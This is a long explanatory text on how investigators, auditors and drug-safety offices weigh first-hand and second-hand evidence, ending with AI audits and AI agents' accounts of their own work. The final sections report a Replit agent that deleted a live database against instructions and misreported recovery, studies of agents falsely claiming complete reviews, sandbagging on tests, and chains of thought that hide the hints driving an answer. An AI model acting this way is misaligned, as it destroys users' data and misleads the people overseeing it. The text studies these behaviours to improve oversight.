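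Investigators can use these sources to correct one another. If a mechanic recorded replacing a valve, the record is only his own account, written at work. They can interview him, but they can also look for the valve in the wreckage and read its serial number.

In the United States, the NTSB divides this work among specialist groups, each of which documents one kind of evidence, such as the aircraft's structure, the weather or witness accounts. Airlines, manufacturers and unions supply some of the members, as they did for flight 587. These members know the equipment but have an interest in the result. Their interests often conflict, so a manufacturer's engineer is likely to notice if an airline's representative leaves something out.

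### Why the facts come before the analysis

Annex 13 divides a final report into four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The analysis may use only information documented in the factual part. An investigator who suspects a faulty fuel pump because of a phone call must therefore put the content of the call in the factual part before relying on it. Readers who reject the conclusion can then start from the same facts and see where they disagree.

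Separating facts from inferences in an accident report also makes it harder for a theory to affect how investigators describe the evidence. "The left engine lay 200 metres from the wing" is a measurable fact, while "the left engine came off first" is an inference. If the inference appears in the factual part, later analysts may treat it as something an investigator observed at the site.

Because their aim is prevention, investigators can act on evidence that a court might exclude. The annex defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and naming one does not assign fault. The authority must also recommend urgent precautions at any stage of the investigation.

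Suppose a retired mechanic says former colleagues told him that they used to tape over a warning light. A court would probably not accept this as proof that the light was taped over in the aircraft that crashed. But an investigator can ask the airline to check the rest of its fleet that afternoon, and if the story is false, the airline has lost only a few hours. The annex requires a closed investigation to be reopened for new and significant evidence, which would include the story if it turned out to matter later.

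In return, the annex bars countries from releasing witness statements, cockpit voice recordings or investigators' opinions for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations. ICAO explains in a note that people may otherwise stop speaking openly to investigators. Anyone who wants a record that the investigators hold should, where possible, get it from its original source. For example, a court can get maintenance logs from the airline.

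American law bars the NTSB's accident reports from civil suits for damages, as the opening pages of its *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000) explain. The board's regulations treat its investigators' factual reports as outside that ban, so a jury may see the measurements but not the board's opinion on the cause. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey*, by contrast, the Supreme Court let a jury hear a Navy investigator's opinion.

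### Flight 800 and the FBI's documents

On the evening of 17 July 1996, Trans World Airlines flight 800, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris, exploded and fell into the Atlantic about eight miles off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. According to a CIA account, investigators almost immediately considered a bomb, a missile and a mechanical failure. Many people on the shore had seen something like a flare or firework before a large fireball, and the FBI began to suspect a missile. Four years later, the NTSB concluded that the fuel tank in the centre of the wing had exploded.

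The NTSB's *Witness Group Study Report* (2000) says the group excluded second-hand accounts. It defined a witness as someone who reported seeing or hearing something in the sky that was probably related to the crash. The group worked from more than 1,500 pages of FBI interview documents, which it did not receive until April 1998. FBI agents had interviewed more than 300 people in the first three days and about 300 more in the following week.

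However, the group acknowledged that "the documents are not first-hand accounts". Agents had taken notes summarising what witnesses said, and clerks had typed the documents from those notes. The agents checked the typed versions, but the witnesses had no chance to. The definition therefore admitted an agent's version of what a witness said, even though it excluded a man who repeated his neighbour's story to the FBI.

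The documents also left out much of what an accident investigator needs. An FBI agent told the group that the earliest ones were meant mainly to provide leads for later interviews. Agents tended to record what seemed relevant to a crime, and most knew little about flying. One file contained suggested questions, including how long "the missile" flew and where the sun was relative to its launch point. Missile experts sat in on some interviews.

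One document shows how a theory can get into a witness statement. Witness 590 described a rising red ball, and the typed version continues, "Upon impact, [redacted] observed a large fireball." Nothing in the document indicates that the witness saw the ball hit anything. The agent's original notes survived and do not contain the word "impact." The NTSB thought the witness probably had not used the word but could not rule it out. Most of the other documents came without notes to compare.

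When agents interviewed people together, they tended to write as if everyone had seen the same thing. One document gives a detailed account from one member of a couple and adds at the end that the other corroborated it. A reader can't tell whether the second person remembered the details independently or just agreed.

### How the group read the documents

The group drew up a worksheet that defined each item and trained nine people to fill it in. At least two of them read each witness's documents independently. They disagreed on at least one key item for 361 of the 755 potential witnesses (48%), and a third reader then settled the disagreement by majority. If two documents about the same witness conflicted, readers relied on the first interview unless the later one seemed intended to correct it.

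The group then reviewed every account in which readers had found a "streak of light", which it had defined as a moving object, such as a flare or shooting star, that came before any fireball. Many documents did not describe how the light moved, so it could be hard to tell a streak from the beginning of the fireball. The group changed the readers' answers for 92 witnesses.

These checks made the coding more consistent, but they could not recover what an agent left out. If an agent wrote "impact" instead of "explosion", three careful readers would all record an impact.

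A closer reading of the documents sometimes changed the findings substantially. The readers identified 35 people who had apparently seen a streak and, at the same time, an aircraft that could have been flight 800. Such people would have been extremely valuable witnesses to a missile attack. Board staff reread the documents and found that only seven met the definition. Of the other 28, nine did not report that the person had seen an aircraft, five described a small aircraft, one recorded someone else's claim to have seen an aircraft, and 13 described no streak or did not place it and the aircraft in the sky at the same time.

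### What the counts could show

Of the 755 people, 736 met the definition of a witness. The main counts overlap, because one person could report several things.

| What the documents recorded | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Saw something related to the crash | 670 |
| Heard something related to the crash | 239 |
| Saw a fireball | 599 |
| Saw the fireball split in two | 200 |
| Saw a streak of light | 258 |
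| Saw both a streak and a fireball | 210 |
| Saw where the streak began | 33 |
| Saw a streak go straight up, or nearly so | 38 |

The 258 reports are good evidence that a light moved in the sky, since people spread along many miles of coast are unlikely to have invented one independently. They are much weaker evidence of the cause, like the reports of fire on flight 587, because a burning aircraft would also look like a moving light.

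In *Witnesses*, a set of slides, the group's chairman, Mayer, explains what people on the ground could have seen if the fuel tank exploded. The explosion took place inside the aircraft and was probably not visible from a distance. The nose then broke off, and the rest of the aircraft flew on, burning, and looked like a streak of light. When the wings failed, the fuel produced a fireball, which split in two as the left wing separated.

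The reported directions give this explanation some support. The main part of the wreckage lay about two nautical miles east and slightly north of the last radar contact. Among the witnesses who did not describe a vertical streak, 90 gave a direction the group could classify. Half of these said east, but 23 said west, so individual reports were not reliable enough to settle the question.

The accounts that fit least well described a streak that rose from the surface or went straight up. Mayer counted 56 of these, or 22% of the streak reports, and suggested that the crippled aircraft's flight, poor summaries and errors of memory might explain them. A missile is the obvious alternative, and the documents alone cannot rule it out.

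Three witnesses' accounts of where the streak began changed in later interviews. Witness 562 first described a flare rising straight up from the ocean. Almost a year later, he said it first appeared 15 to 20 degrees above the horizon. Witness 536 first described a flare that came from the water, and later one that began three inches above the horizon. Witness 571 had reported cheap fireworks coming off the beach, but a later interview made clear that he had first noticed the light in mid-flight.

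The NTSB attributes the changes to careful questioning, which is plausible because someone who sees a light above the sea can easily assume it came from the sea. But CIA analysts had asked the FBI for more information about some witnesses, and their work probably prompted several of the later interviews. Interviewers who doubted the missile theory could also have asked leading questions, and without recordings nobody outside the room can check whether they did. For witness 571, the NTSB had no document about the decisive interview and relied on what CIA analysts said the FBI had learned from him.

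The FBI documents record only one interview for 650 of the 755 people, so the same correction could not be tried on most of the others. Some of the remaining reports of a launch from the surface may contain the same mistake, but it would be wrong to assume they all do.

### Comparing witnesses with other records

The investigators learned more by comparing accounts with evidence that had not passed through an FBI agent. A passenger in seat 5F of USAir flight 217 had seen an aircraft's blinking lights below him, then a light like a flare 15 to 20 seconds later, then an explosion. The investigators used radar data to work out where both aircraft were and what the passenger could see from his window. Flight 800's fuel tank explosion was outside his view, so he did not see a missile striking the aircraft at that moment, although his account sounds like a description of one.

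The helicopter pilot who saw a fast red streak was also an experienced observer. The helicopter headed straight for the falling fireball, and its radar track shows that it set off about 43 seconds after the tank exploded. Mayer concluded that the pilot had seen a late stage of the break-up. The track does not record what the pilot saw, but it gives a time that does not depend on his memory.

Pilots' radio calls had another advantage, because air traffic control had recorded them. The captain of Eastwind flight 507 reported an explosion 38 seconds after the last radar return from flight 800. A few minutes later, he described two fireballs and a light he had taken for another aircraft's landing light. Neither television coverage nor an agent's summary can have influenced his words. Altitudes were harder for pilots to judge, and their estimates for the fireball or explosion ranged from about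 1,000 to 15,000 feet.

Some accounts contained more detail than anyone could have seen. One witness, 15.7 nautical miles away, described "fissures" appearing on the aircraft. At that distance, a 747 seen from the side would look about a quarter as wide as the full moon. The witness may have combined a sighting with later news reports in good faith.

In April 2000, investigators watched missile launches in Florida to learn what a witness would see. Observers up to 14 miles away all saw a rapidly rising light. They presumably knew where to look, so the test does not show that people on a beach would have noticed it. Mayer argued that a missile attack should have produced one fast rising streak and then a second, slower one from the crippled aircraft. He said the witnesses did not describe this.

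That is a little too simple, since three people named in the group's own study reported two rising streaks. Three out of 258 is still very few, although many people could have missed the first light.

Investigators agreed that most witnesses had seen the burning aircraft, but this did not settle how it had flown. The CIA worked from the FBI's interviews and made an animation in which the aircraft climbed several thousand feet after the explosion. The Village Voice's *Still Bearing Witness* describes how the CIA's account and the NTSB's differed over what people had seen. An analyst who starts from the interview summaries can adjust the flight path until it matches them, so the match does not show that the path is right, and radar and wreckage provide a better test.

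The witness group, which included members from Boeing, TWA and the pilots' and machinists' unions, agreed unanimously that no study of the eyewitness accounts alone could prove or refute any cause. Boeing and TWA had reason to prefer a missile as the cause, since it would have cleared them of most of the blame, so their agreement makes the conclusion more credible. The group also discouraged readers from relying on individual accounts, because people could find a handful to support many different theories.

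### Reports made before an accident

Investigators can examine wreckage after an accident, but after a near miss they may have only the memories of the people involved. Aviation authorities therefore try to make it safe for crews to report their own mistakes.

The US space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a report. Analysts may call the pilot with questions before NASA removes names and other identifying details. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it normally waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and a few other conditions are met.

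The waiver protects only the person who files a report. A co-pilot who was also at fault has to file separately to be protected, so NASA often receives two first-hand accounts of the same event.

NASA warns that the reports are voluntary and unverified, so their number cannot show how common a problem is. If reports about one runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or a local flying club may have told its members about the system. NASA does regard the number of reports on a type of event as a lower limit on how often it happens. Because names are removed, a researcher who finds a puzzling report years later cannot ask the pilot what it meant.

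Many US airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually a union reviews employees' reports. The programmes call a report "sole-source" if everything the FAA knows about the event came from the report or from following it up. The term describes how the FAA learned of the event, not how the employee did. The FAA gives up little by treating these reports leniently, since without them it would have had nothing to investigate. If radar also recorded the mistake, the FAA could have pursued the pilot without the report.

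A sole-source report is useful for finding hazards but by definition has no corroboration. An airline can warn crews about a confusing switch based on one such report, but it would need more evidence before concluding that another pilot had used the switch carelessly.

European Union Regulation 376/2014 requires certain people to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. They include the pilot in command, or the next most senior crew member if the pilot can't report, as well as air traffic controllers and people who design, maintain or handle aircraft. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the occurrence. A maintenance engineer who discovers a crack has to report it even if nobody saw it form. Anyone else can report voluntarily.

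The regulation generally stops employers from using a report against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions. National authorities also should not start proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only from the report. These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct or a very serious disregard of an obvious risk.

Protecting people named in a report is especially important for second-hand information, because a mechanic who hears that a colleague skipped an inspection may say nothing to avoid getting the colleague fired. The EU rule gives him less reason to keep quiet.

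### Drug reactions reported by someone else

Harm from a medicine seldom has an eyewitness, unlike a near miss. A patient notices a rash, a doctor examines it, and a pharmacist knows which tablets the patient collected, but none of them sees the drug cause it. Drug-safety offices therefore accept reports of suspected harm, including harm to someone other than the reporter.

European guidance on monitoring medicines requires four things for a valid report:

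- an identifiable person who reports it
- an identifiable patient
- at least one suspected medicine
- at least one suspected adverse reaction

The patient's full name isn't necessary, and an age, a sex or initials can be enough. The international guideline ICH E2D has the same basic elements. Under this guideline, the recipient of a second-hand report should make every reasonable effort to verify that the patient and the reporter exist.

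Suppose a woman tells a drug company that her brother, aged 54, had a severe rash after taking one of its antibiotics. She did not see him take the tablets and heard about the rash by phone, but her report can still meet all four conditions. The company should try to contact the brother and, with his permission, his doctor, who can say when the rash began and whether he was taking anything else. If she had said only that "some people" became ill on the drug, the report would lack an identifiable patient, but the company should still keep it and try to find out who those people were.

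A serious case must reach the EU's database within 15 days after the company has the minimum information, so the sister's account may arrive before anyone has spoken to her brother. This speed lets regulators start looking for a pattern if 20 similar reports come in from different countries, without waiting for each patient's complete medical records.

The same patient may also appear several times if his sister, his doctor and his pharmacist all report the rash. The database's staff look for duplicates by comparing details such as age, dates and medicines, which is one reason they insist on an identifiable patient. Even after removing duplicates, they cannot calculate how often the drug causes a rash, because they don't know how many cases went unreported and the reports don't show how many people took the drug.

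The FBI also treated its first interviews on Long Island as leads. But the NTSB's group received the summaries of those interviews almost two years later, after many witnesses had talked to their families and watched the news. By contrast, a drug company that calls the brother within a week can still ask to see the packet.

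## How do auditors rank statements, documents and their own observation?

An auditor usually arrives long after the events she has to check. When she examines a company's accounts in February, she did not see a delivery arrive at its warehouse the previous June, and the people who unloaded the lorry may not remember it. She has to rely on invoices, delivery notes, bank records and what the staff tell her. Audit standards therefore allow many kinds of evidence but rank them by reliability.

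### What counts as better evidence

For companies listed on US stock exchanges, the ranking is in *AS 1105*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those companies' auditors. The standard's latest amendments apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, as the PCAOB (2025) confirmed in a later policy statement. Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500) or a national version of it, such as IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500, Audit Evidence* (2023).

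Under AS 1105, evidence that the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it, and an original document is more reliable than a copy. The company's own records are more reliable if it has effective controls, which are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second person to approve each payment.

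ISA 500 has a similar ranking and also places written evidence above spoken evidence, according to Acowtancy's *The relevance and reliability of audit evidence*, a set of notes for accountancy students. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a Kenyan accountancy institute's manual, also ranks written evidence higher. AS 1105 does not include this rule in its general ranking, though it limits what an auditor may conclude from conversations with staff.

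These tendencies all have exceptions. According to the Kenyan manual, for instance, evidence from inside a company may be more reliable if it comes from several employees. That is true only if they know the facts independently. Three accountants who repeat what the finance director told them are no better than three colleagues who repeat the packer's story about the forklift. Under AS 1105, getting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality.

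Direct observation has limits too. An auditor who watches staff count the pallets in a warehouse learns how they count on that day, and AS 1105 warns that people may work differently when someone is watching. If she counts the pallets herself, she has excellent evidence that they exist but almost none that the company owns them. A contract or an invoice is better evidence of ownership than her own count.

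A document from an outsider can also become less reliable if it passes through the company before reaching the auditor. Suppose the finance department emails her a bank statement as a PDF. The bank is independent, but the finance department could have edited the file. Amendments to AS 1105 that the PCAOB adopted in June 2024 require her to find out where the company got such information and how the company handled it. She must then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent a change. She could avoid most of this work by asking the bank to write to her directly.

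The preference for originals fits electronic records less well. CAQ (2023), a trade group for auditors, asked the PCAOB to update its discussion of "original documents". Under the current text, originals still rank above digitised documents, whose reliability depends on the company's controls over conversion and storage. A forklift's speed log never had a paper original, and an exact copy of the file is as informative as the file in the control unit, so it is more useful to ask who could have altered the log than whether the file is the original.

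### Why asking staff is not enough

Under AS 1105, an auditor cannot conclude that a control works solely because the company's staff say it does. A manager may describe the official procedure without knowing that the night shift ignores it, or may know and choose not to say so. The auditor also cannot check the manager's answer unless it leads to a record, a physical object or another person.

Auditors of US government programmes follow standards from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. GAO's *Requirements*, a web page on the evidence rules, divides evidence into physical, documentary and testimonial types. Testimony is generally more reliable if the person can speak freely, has no bias and has direct knowledge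 of the subject. A packer interviewed in front of her supervisor would not meet the first condition, even if she saw everything.

GAO also tells auditors to find out how officials checked that the information they provide is reliable. If an official reports that a programme trained 9,000 people, the auditor should ask whether anyone compared that number with attendance lists. The auditor often learns that a confident official is repeating a figure from somebody else's spreadsheet.

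If important evidence remains doubtful, the auditor can look for corroboration, narrow the audit so that she no longer needs that evidence, or explain its limits in her report. GAO also allows her to report the weakness itself as a finding. If a training programme has no attendance lists, for example, the finding that nobody can show how many people completed it may be more useful than an estimate.

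Companies also hire auditors to check their management systems, such as their procedures for quality or safety. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), known as ISO 19011, defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant and "verifiable". A spoken statement, even a second-hand one, can therefore count if the auditor can check it. For example, "Priya approved the change on 3 March" would qualify, but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check.

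ISO published this edition in May 2026, and the main changes expand its guidance on remote auditing. A video call lets an auditor observe a warehouse from another country, but the employee holding the phone decides which aisles she sees, so the auditor should at least choose the route.

### One claim, four tests

Suppose an AI developer claims that "every high-risk model change was reviewed" last year. Its policy requires a safety reviewer to approve each such change before release. An auditor could test the claim in four ways.

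| Test | What a good result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Interview the head of safety | She believes her team reviewed every high-risk change | Whether she knew about every change |
| Read the policy | The company had a rule requiring review | Whether anyone followed it |
| Trace a sample of changes to their review records | The sampled changes have approvals dated before release | Whether the company reviewed the other changes, and how carefully |
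| Repeat the check on a changed model | The recorded result was correct | Whether anyone did the check before release |

The sample is the best single test of this claim, but only if the auditor draws it from the right list. If she picks 25 files from the folder of completed reviews, she will find 25 reviews, because a change that nobody reviewed has no file there. She has to start from a list of changes, preferably one that the release software produced automatically, and look for a review of each change. AS 1105 makes the general point that the relevance of evidence depends on how the auditor designs her test.

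The auditor also has to consider who decided which changes were high-risk. An engineer in a hurry can avoid a review by labelling a change low-risk, so the auditor should look at some of the changes labelled low-risk too.

Sample size also matters. Suppose the company made 400 high-risk changes and skipped the review for 20 of them. A random sample of 25 would miss all 20 about 27% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 4% of the time. If all 60 sampled changes have reviews, the auditor has good evidence that the company reviewed at least 95% of its high-risk changes. She still cannot confirm that it reviewed every one, although a single missing review would disprove that claim.

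Auditors could use software to compare all 400 changes with the review records, since AS 1105 allows them to examine every item. This would show whether each change has an approval on file, but not whether the reviewer read anything. If one person approved 50 changes in four minutes, an auditor would learn more about the review from the timestamps than from the approvals.

Repeating the check gives the auditor the most direct evidence, since she runs the safety tests and sees the results herself. But she learns only whether the model passes the tests today. The model could pass even if someone skipped the review in March and created the paperwork the night before she arrived. Her first-hand evidence would then be accurate but would not support the company's claim about the March review. To detect backdated paperwork, she would need something like the review system's edit history, which the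 reviewer could not easily change.

The interview is weak evidence, but it is a sensible place to start. The head of safety can tell the auditor where the company keeps its records and which team once released a change over a holiday weekend. The auditor can then include that weekend in her tests, though she can't treat changes she picked because of the interview as a random sample.

### Why courts and auditors disagree

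Auditors would often rather have the minutes of a meeting than a participant's memory of it six months later, while American courts prefer a live witness whom a lawyer can question. Auditors routinely work with ordinary business records, and courts admit many of these too, but as an exception to the hearsay rule.

Much of the difference comes from the number of facts at issue. A trial may depend on whether one forklift was speeding, so it is worth spending an afternoon questioning the packer about where she stood. An auditor may have to form an opinion on thousands of payments or 400 model changes. No one could remember them all, and questioning every engineer would take months.

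Courts and audits expose false accounts differently. In court, the other side has a lawyer with a strong reason to find the weak point in a witness's story. An audit has no such opponent, and most of the people the auditor interviews work for the company whose claims she is testing, so she compares separate records. If an invoice is false, the delivery note, the stock count and the bank record may not agree with it, and anyone trying to deceive her has to falsify them all consistently.

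Older documents also have the advantage that their writers usually didn't know what the auditor would ask. For example, an engineer might record a failed test in March so that a colleague can fix the model. When an auditor interviews him in December, he knows that the company's reputation may depend on his answer. The Supreme Court worried about a similar motive in *Palmer v. Hoffman*. A memo that a company writes for its auditor deserves the same suspicion and is not much better evidence than an interview, even though it is written down.

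The preference for documents is least safe when the documents may be fraudulent. Under AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests that a document is not genuine. In such a case, a clerk's statement that her manager told her to change the dates may be stronger evidence than a complete set of matching files. An auditor who dismissed her statement because documents outrank speech would be misapplying the ranking.

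### How far an AI auditor takes the company's word

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable AI models. The levels depend on how much the auditor can examine and how far she must rely on the company's statements. The paper describes the cost estimates below as highly uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Reliance on the company | What she could still miss | Estimated cost |
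|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of the model through a software interface, some internal documents, key staff | Accepts most of its statements | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes the company is not actively deceiving her | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
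| AAL-3 | All models and any process or decision, with monitoring over several years | Assumes that the monitoring works | Highly sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and hardware tests | Allows for determined attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

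At AAL-1, the auditor has much better evidence about the model than about the company. She can run her own tests to see whether the model helps with a cyberattack. But for the claim about reviewing model changes, she would have little more than the interview and the policy document. She would also receive unverified formal statements, called attestations, about how the company trained the model. A financial auditor could not conclude from such evidence that a control worked, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call this an audit.

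At AAL-2, the auditor would get the release checklists and decision records she needs for a proper sample. She would also repeat some of the company's own safety tests to check whether it ran them as described. At AAL-3, she could follow major decisions as the company made them instead of reconstructing them later.

Even an auditor's own tests of a model have a weakness like the one AS 1105 describes for people under observation. A model may perform worse on a test than it can elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. An AAL-2 auditor would look for sandbagging by examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers. She would also compare statistical signatures of the tested and released models to check that they are the same model.

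Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon.

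The minimum is reasonable as a starting point, since outside tests are better than none. But readers may see the word "audit" and assume someone checked the company's statements. An AAL-1 report should list which of its conclusions come from the auditor's tests and which repeat an attestation.

### Secrecy and cost

A company has good reasons to limit what auditors can see. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, could run the model without the company's safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and logs may contain users' private conversations. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects secrets fairly well while letting some auditors see the original records.

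They also suggest having AI software summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. This is a weaker solution because a summary is second-hand evidence. If the company chooses the software and the files, the auditor cannot tell which files were withheld or what the summaries omit. She could reduce the problem by choosing a random sample of files and comparing the originals with their summaries on site.

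The paper would let companies publish a shortened or redacted report while their boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full one. The public would depend on the auditor's account of evidence it cannot inspect, much as shareholders do with a company's accounts. That makes the auditor's independence more important, and a company that pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in wider demand for audits.

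The estimated fees are small for the largest AI developers, but a company with 20 employees could struggle to pay $300,000. Staff time may be harder to spare than money, since the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often the ones fixing the problems she asks about. Brundage and colleagues accept that a lower level may be appropriate where a mistaken audit would do less harm.

The paper also calls for governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and proposes a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Audits of AI companies would need repeating more often than audits of accounts because, the paper warns, a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. If an auditor finishes her sample of model changes in June and the company releases an unreviewed change in July, her report still describes the earlier changes accurately. But a customer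 who relies on it in August may not realise that it doesn't cover the model he is using.

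## What is first-hand evidence of what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a database, often while its user is doing something else. An auditor can question an engineer who released an unreviewed model change, but when an agent causes harm, there may be no such person to question. The agent usually finishes by writing a message about what it did, so the easiest account of an incident to get often comes from the system that caused it.

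### The database that was not lost

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told it to change nothing, but it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission and panicked. It also told him that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not work.

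The rollback did work. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, listed database changes as reversible by rollback. But according to SaaStr, the business community that Lemkin founded, the agent had no access to the documentation on backups. So although the agent had carried out the deletion itself, it had no good basis for what it wrote about recovery.

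The agent made three claims, and each needs different evidence. Checking the database can show whether the records were gone, and trying the rollback shows whether they were recoverable. No record could directly confirm that the agent panicked. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

### Six sources and what they register

An investigator of an incident like this one may have up to six sources.

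| Source | What it registers directly | What remains an inference | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who watched | What appeared on the screen | What the agent did out of view, and why | The user, by forgetting or misdescribing it |
| Server logs | Requests that reached the server, with times and account names | Which person or agent was using the account | Anyone who can edit the log, perhaps including the agent |
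| The agent's transcript | Its inputs, messages and tool commands, and the results it received | Whether a command had its intended effect outside the transcript | The company that stores it, or the agent if it can reach the file |
| The chain of thought | The text the model wrote before acting | What actually drove the action | The developer, for example by showing only a summary |
| The agent's later explanation | The words it produced when someone asked | What it did and why | The person asking, through the wording of the question |
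| A summary by another AI | Nothing about the event itself | Everything it reports about the event | Whoever chose the files, the model and its instructions |

A transcript contains both machine records and the model's own text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the model does not compose the log of tool commands. The scaffold, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools, records each command as it happens. The model writes the plans and reports around those commands. If a transcript contains a delete command followed by the sentence "I have safely removed the test data", the command is a machine record and the sentence is the model's claim.

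No single organisation necessarily has a complete record of what an agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company operating an agent can generally see all the agent's outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only what involves its own service. A bank would have a record of a transfer but not of the email that prompted it. The operating company can also see the agent's inputs, but to protect users' privacy it may choose not to keep them. The bank's log covers less than the operating company's transcript, but it can corroborate the transcript because a different organisation made and stored the log.

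### What agents put in their reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Reports were no more or less complete in sessions that later needed human correction. The more an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. Leaving actions out is not necessarily a fault, since few developers want a list of every file the agent opened. But if a report doesn't mention an action, an investigator cannot conclude from this that the agent didn't take it.

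Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether the claims that appear in agents' reports are true. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each set was small enough for the models to take in at once. The researchers leniently counted a file as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the agent.

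In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent missed at least one file. Among those 774, it falsely claimed a complete review in 409, did not mention the gap in 213 and disclosed it in 152, so about 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed defects planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. These findings don't depend on whether an agent meant to deceive anyone. An AI judge classified the reports, but the researchers gave it a list of the files each agent had covered, which they had compiled from the transcripts without using a model.

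A report can also describe a real action but overstate what it established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that filtered the output of a code checker down to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms". That line shows that the checker ran, but not what it found. The paper recommends that reports state only what an action established and list the remaining checks separately. For instance, a report could state that a program started in 19 milliseconds with a simulated client. The paper does not yet include a test of whether such reports lead people to better decisions.

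Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, and the main agent's report on that work is second-hand. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The warehouse supervisor did the same when he wrote down the packer's estimate of the forklift's speed.

A summary by a separate AI system adds another retelling. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether session logs supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported and rejected seven of the 36 they found supported. These 99 claims were harder than average because simple matching rules had already dealt with the easier ones. The researchers were right to draw no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

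OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data. Investigators with thousands of pages to read may still need AI tools, as METR did when it used AI analysts to study the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A person should check a sample of the AI's claims against the original records, as with the summaries an auditor receives. This is easier if each claim cites its log entry.

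### Whether a chain of thought reveals what drove an answer

The chain of thought looks like better evidence of motive than a later explanation, because the model writes it before acting. Researchers usually test it by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought cites the hint as a reason.

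In a 2025 experiment of this kind, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer.

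The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those stating that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. An investigator may therefore miss an influence that looks like ordinary consistency, even while learning about one that looks like cheating.

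These percentages depend heavily on the method. Grading the same cases a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criterion for acknowledgement was broader and the model may have changed. Neither grading method was checked against human judgements.

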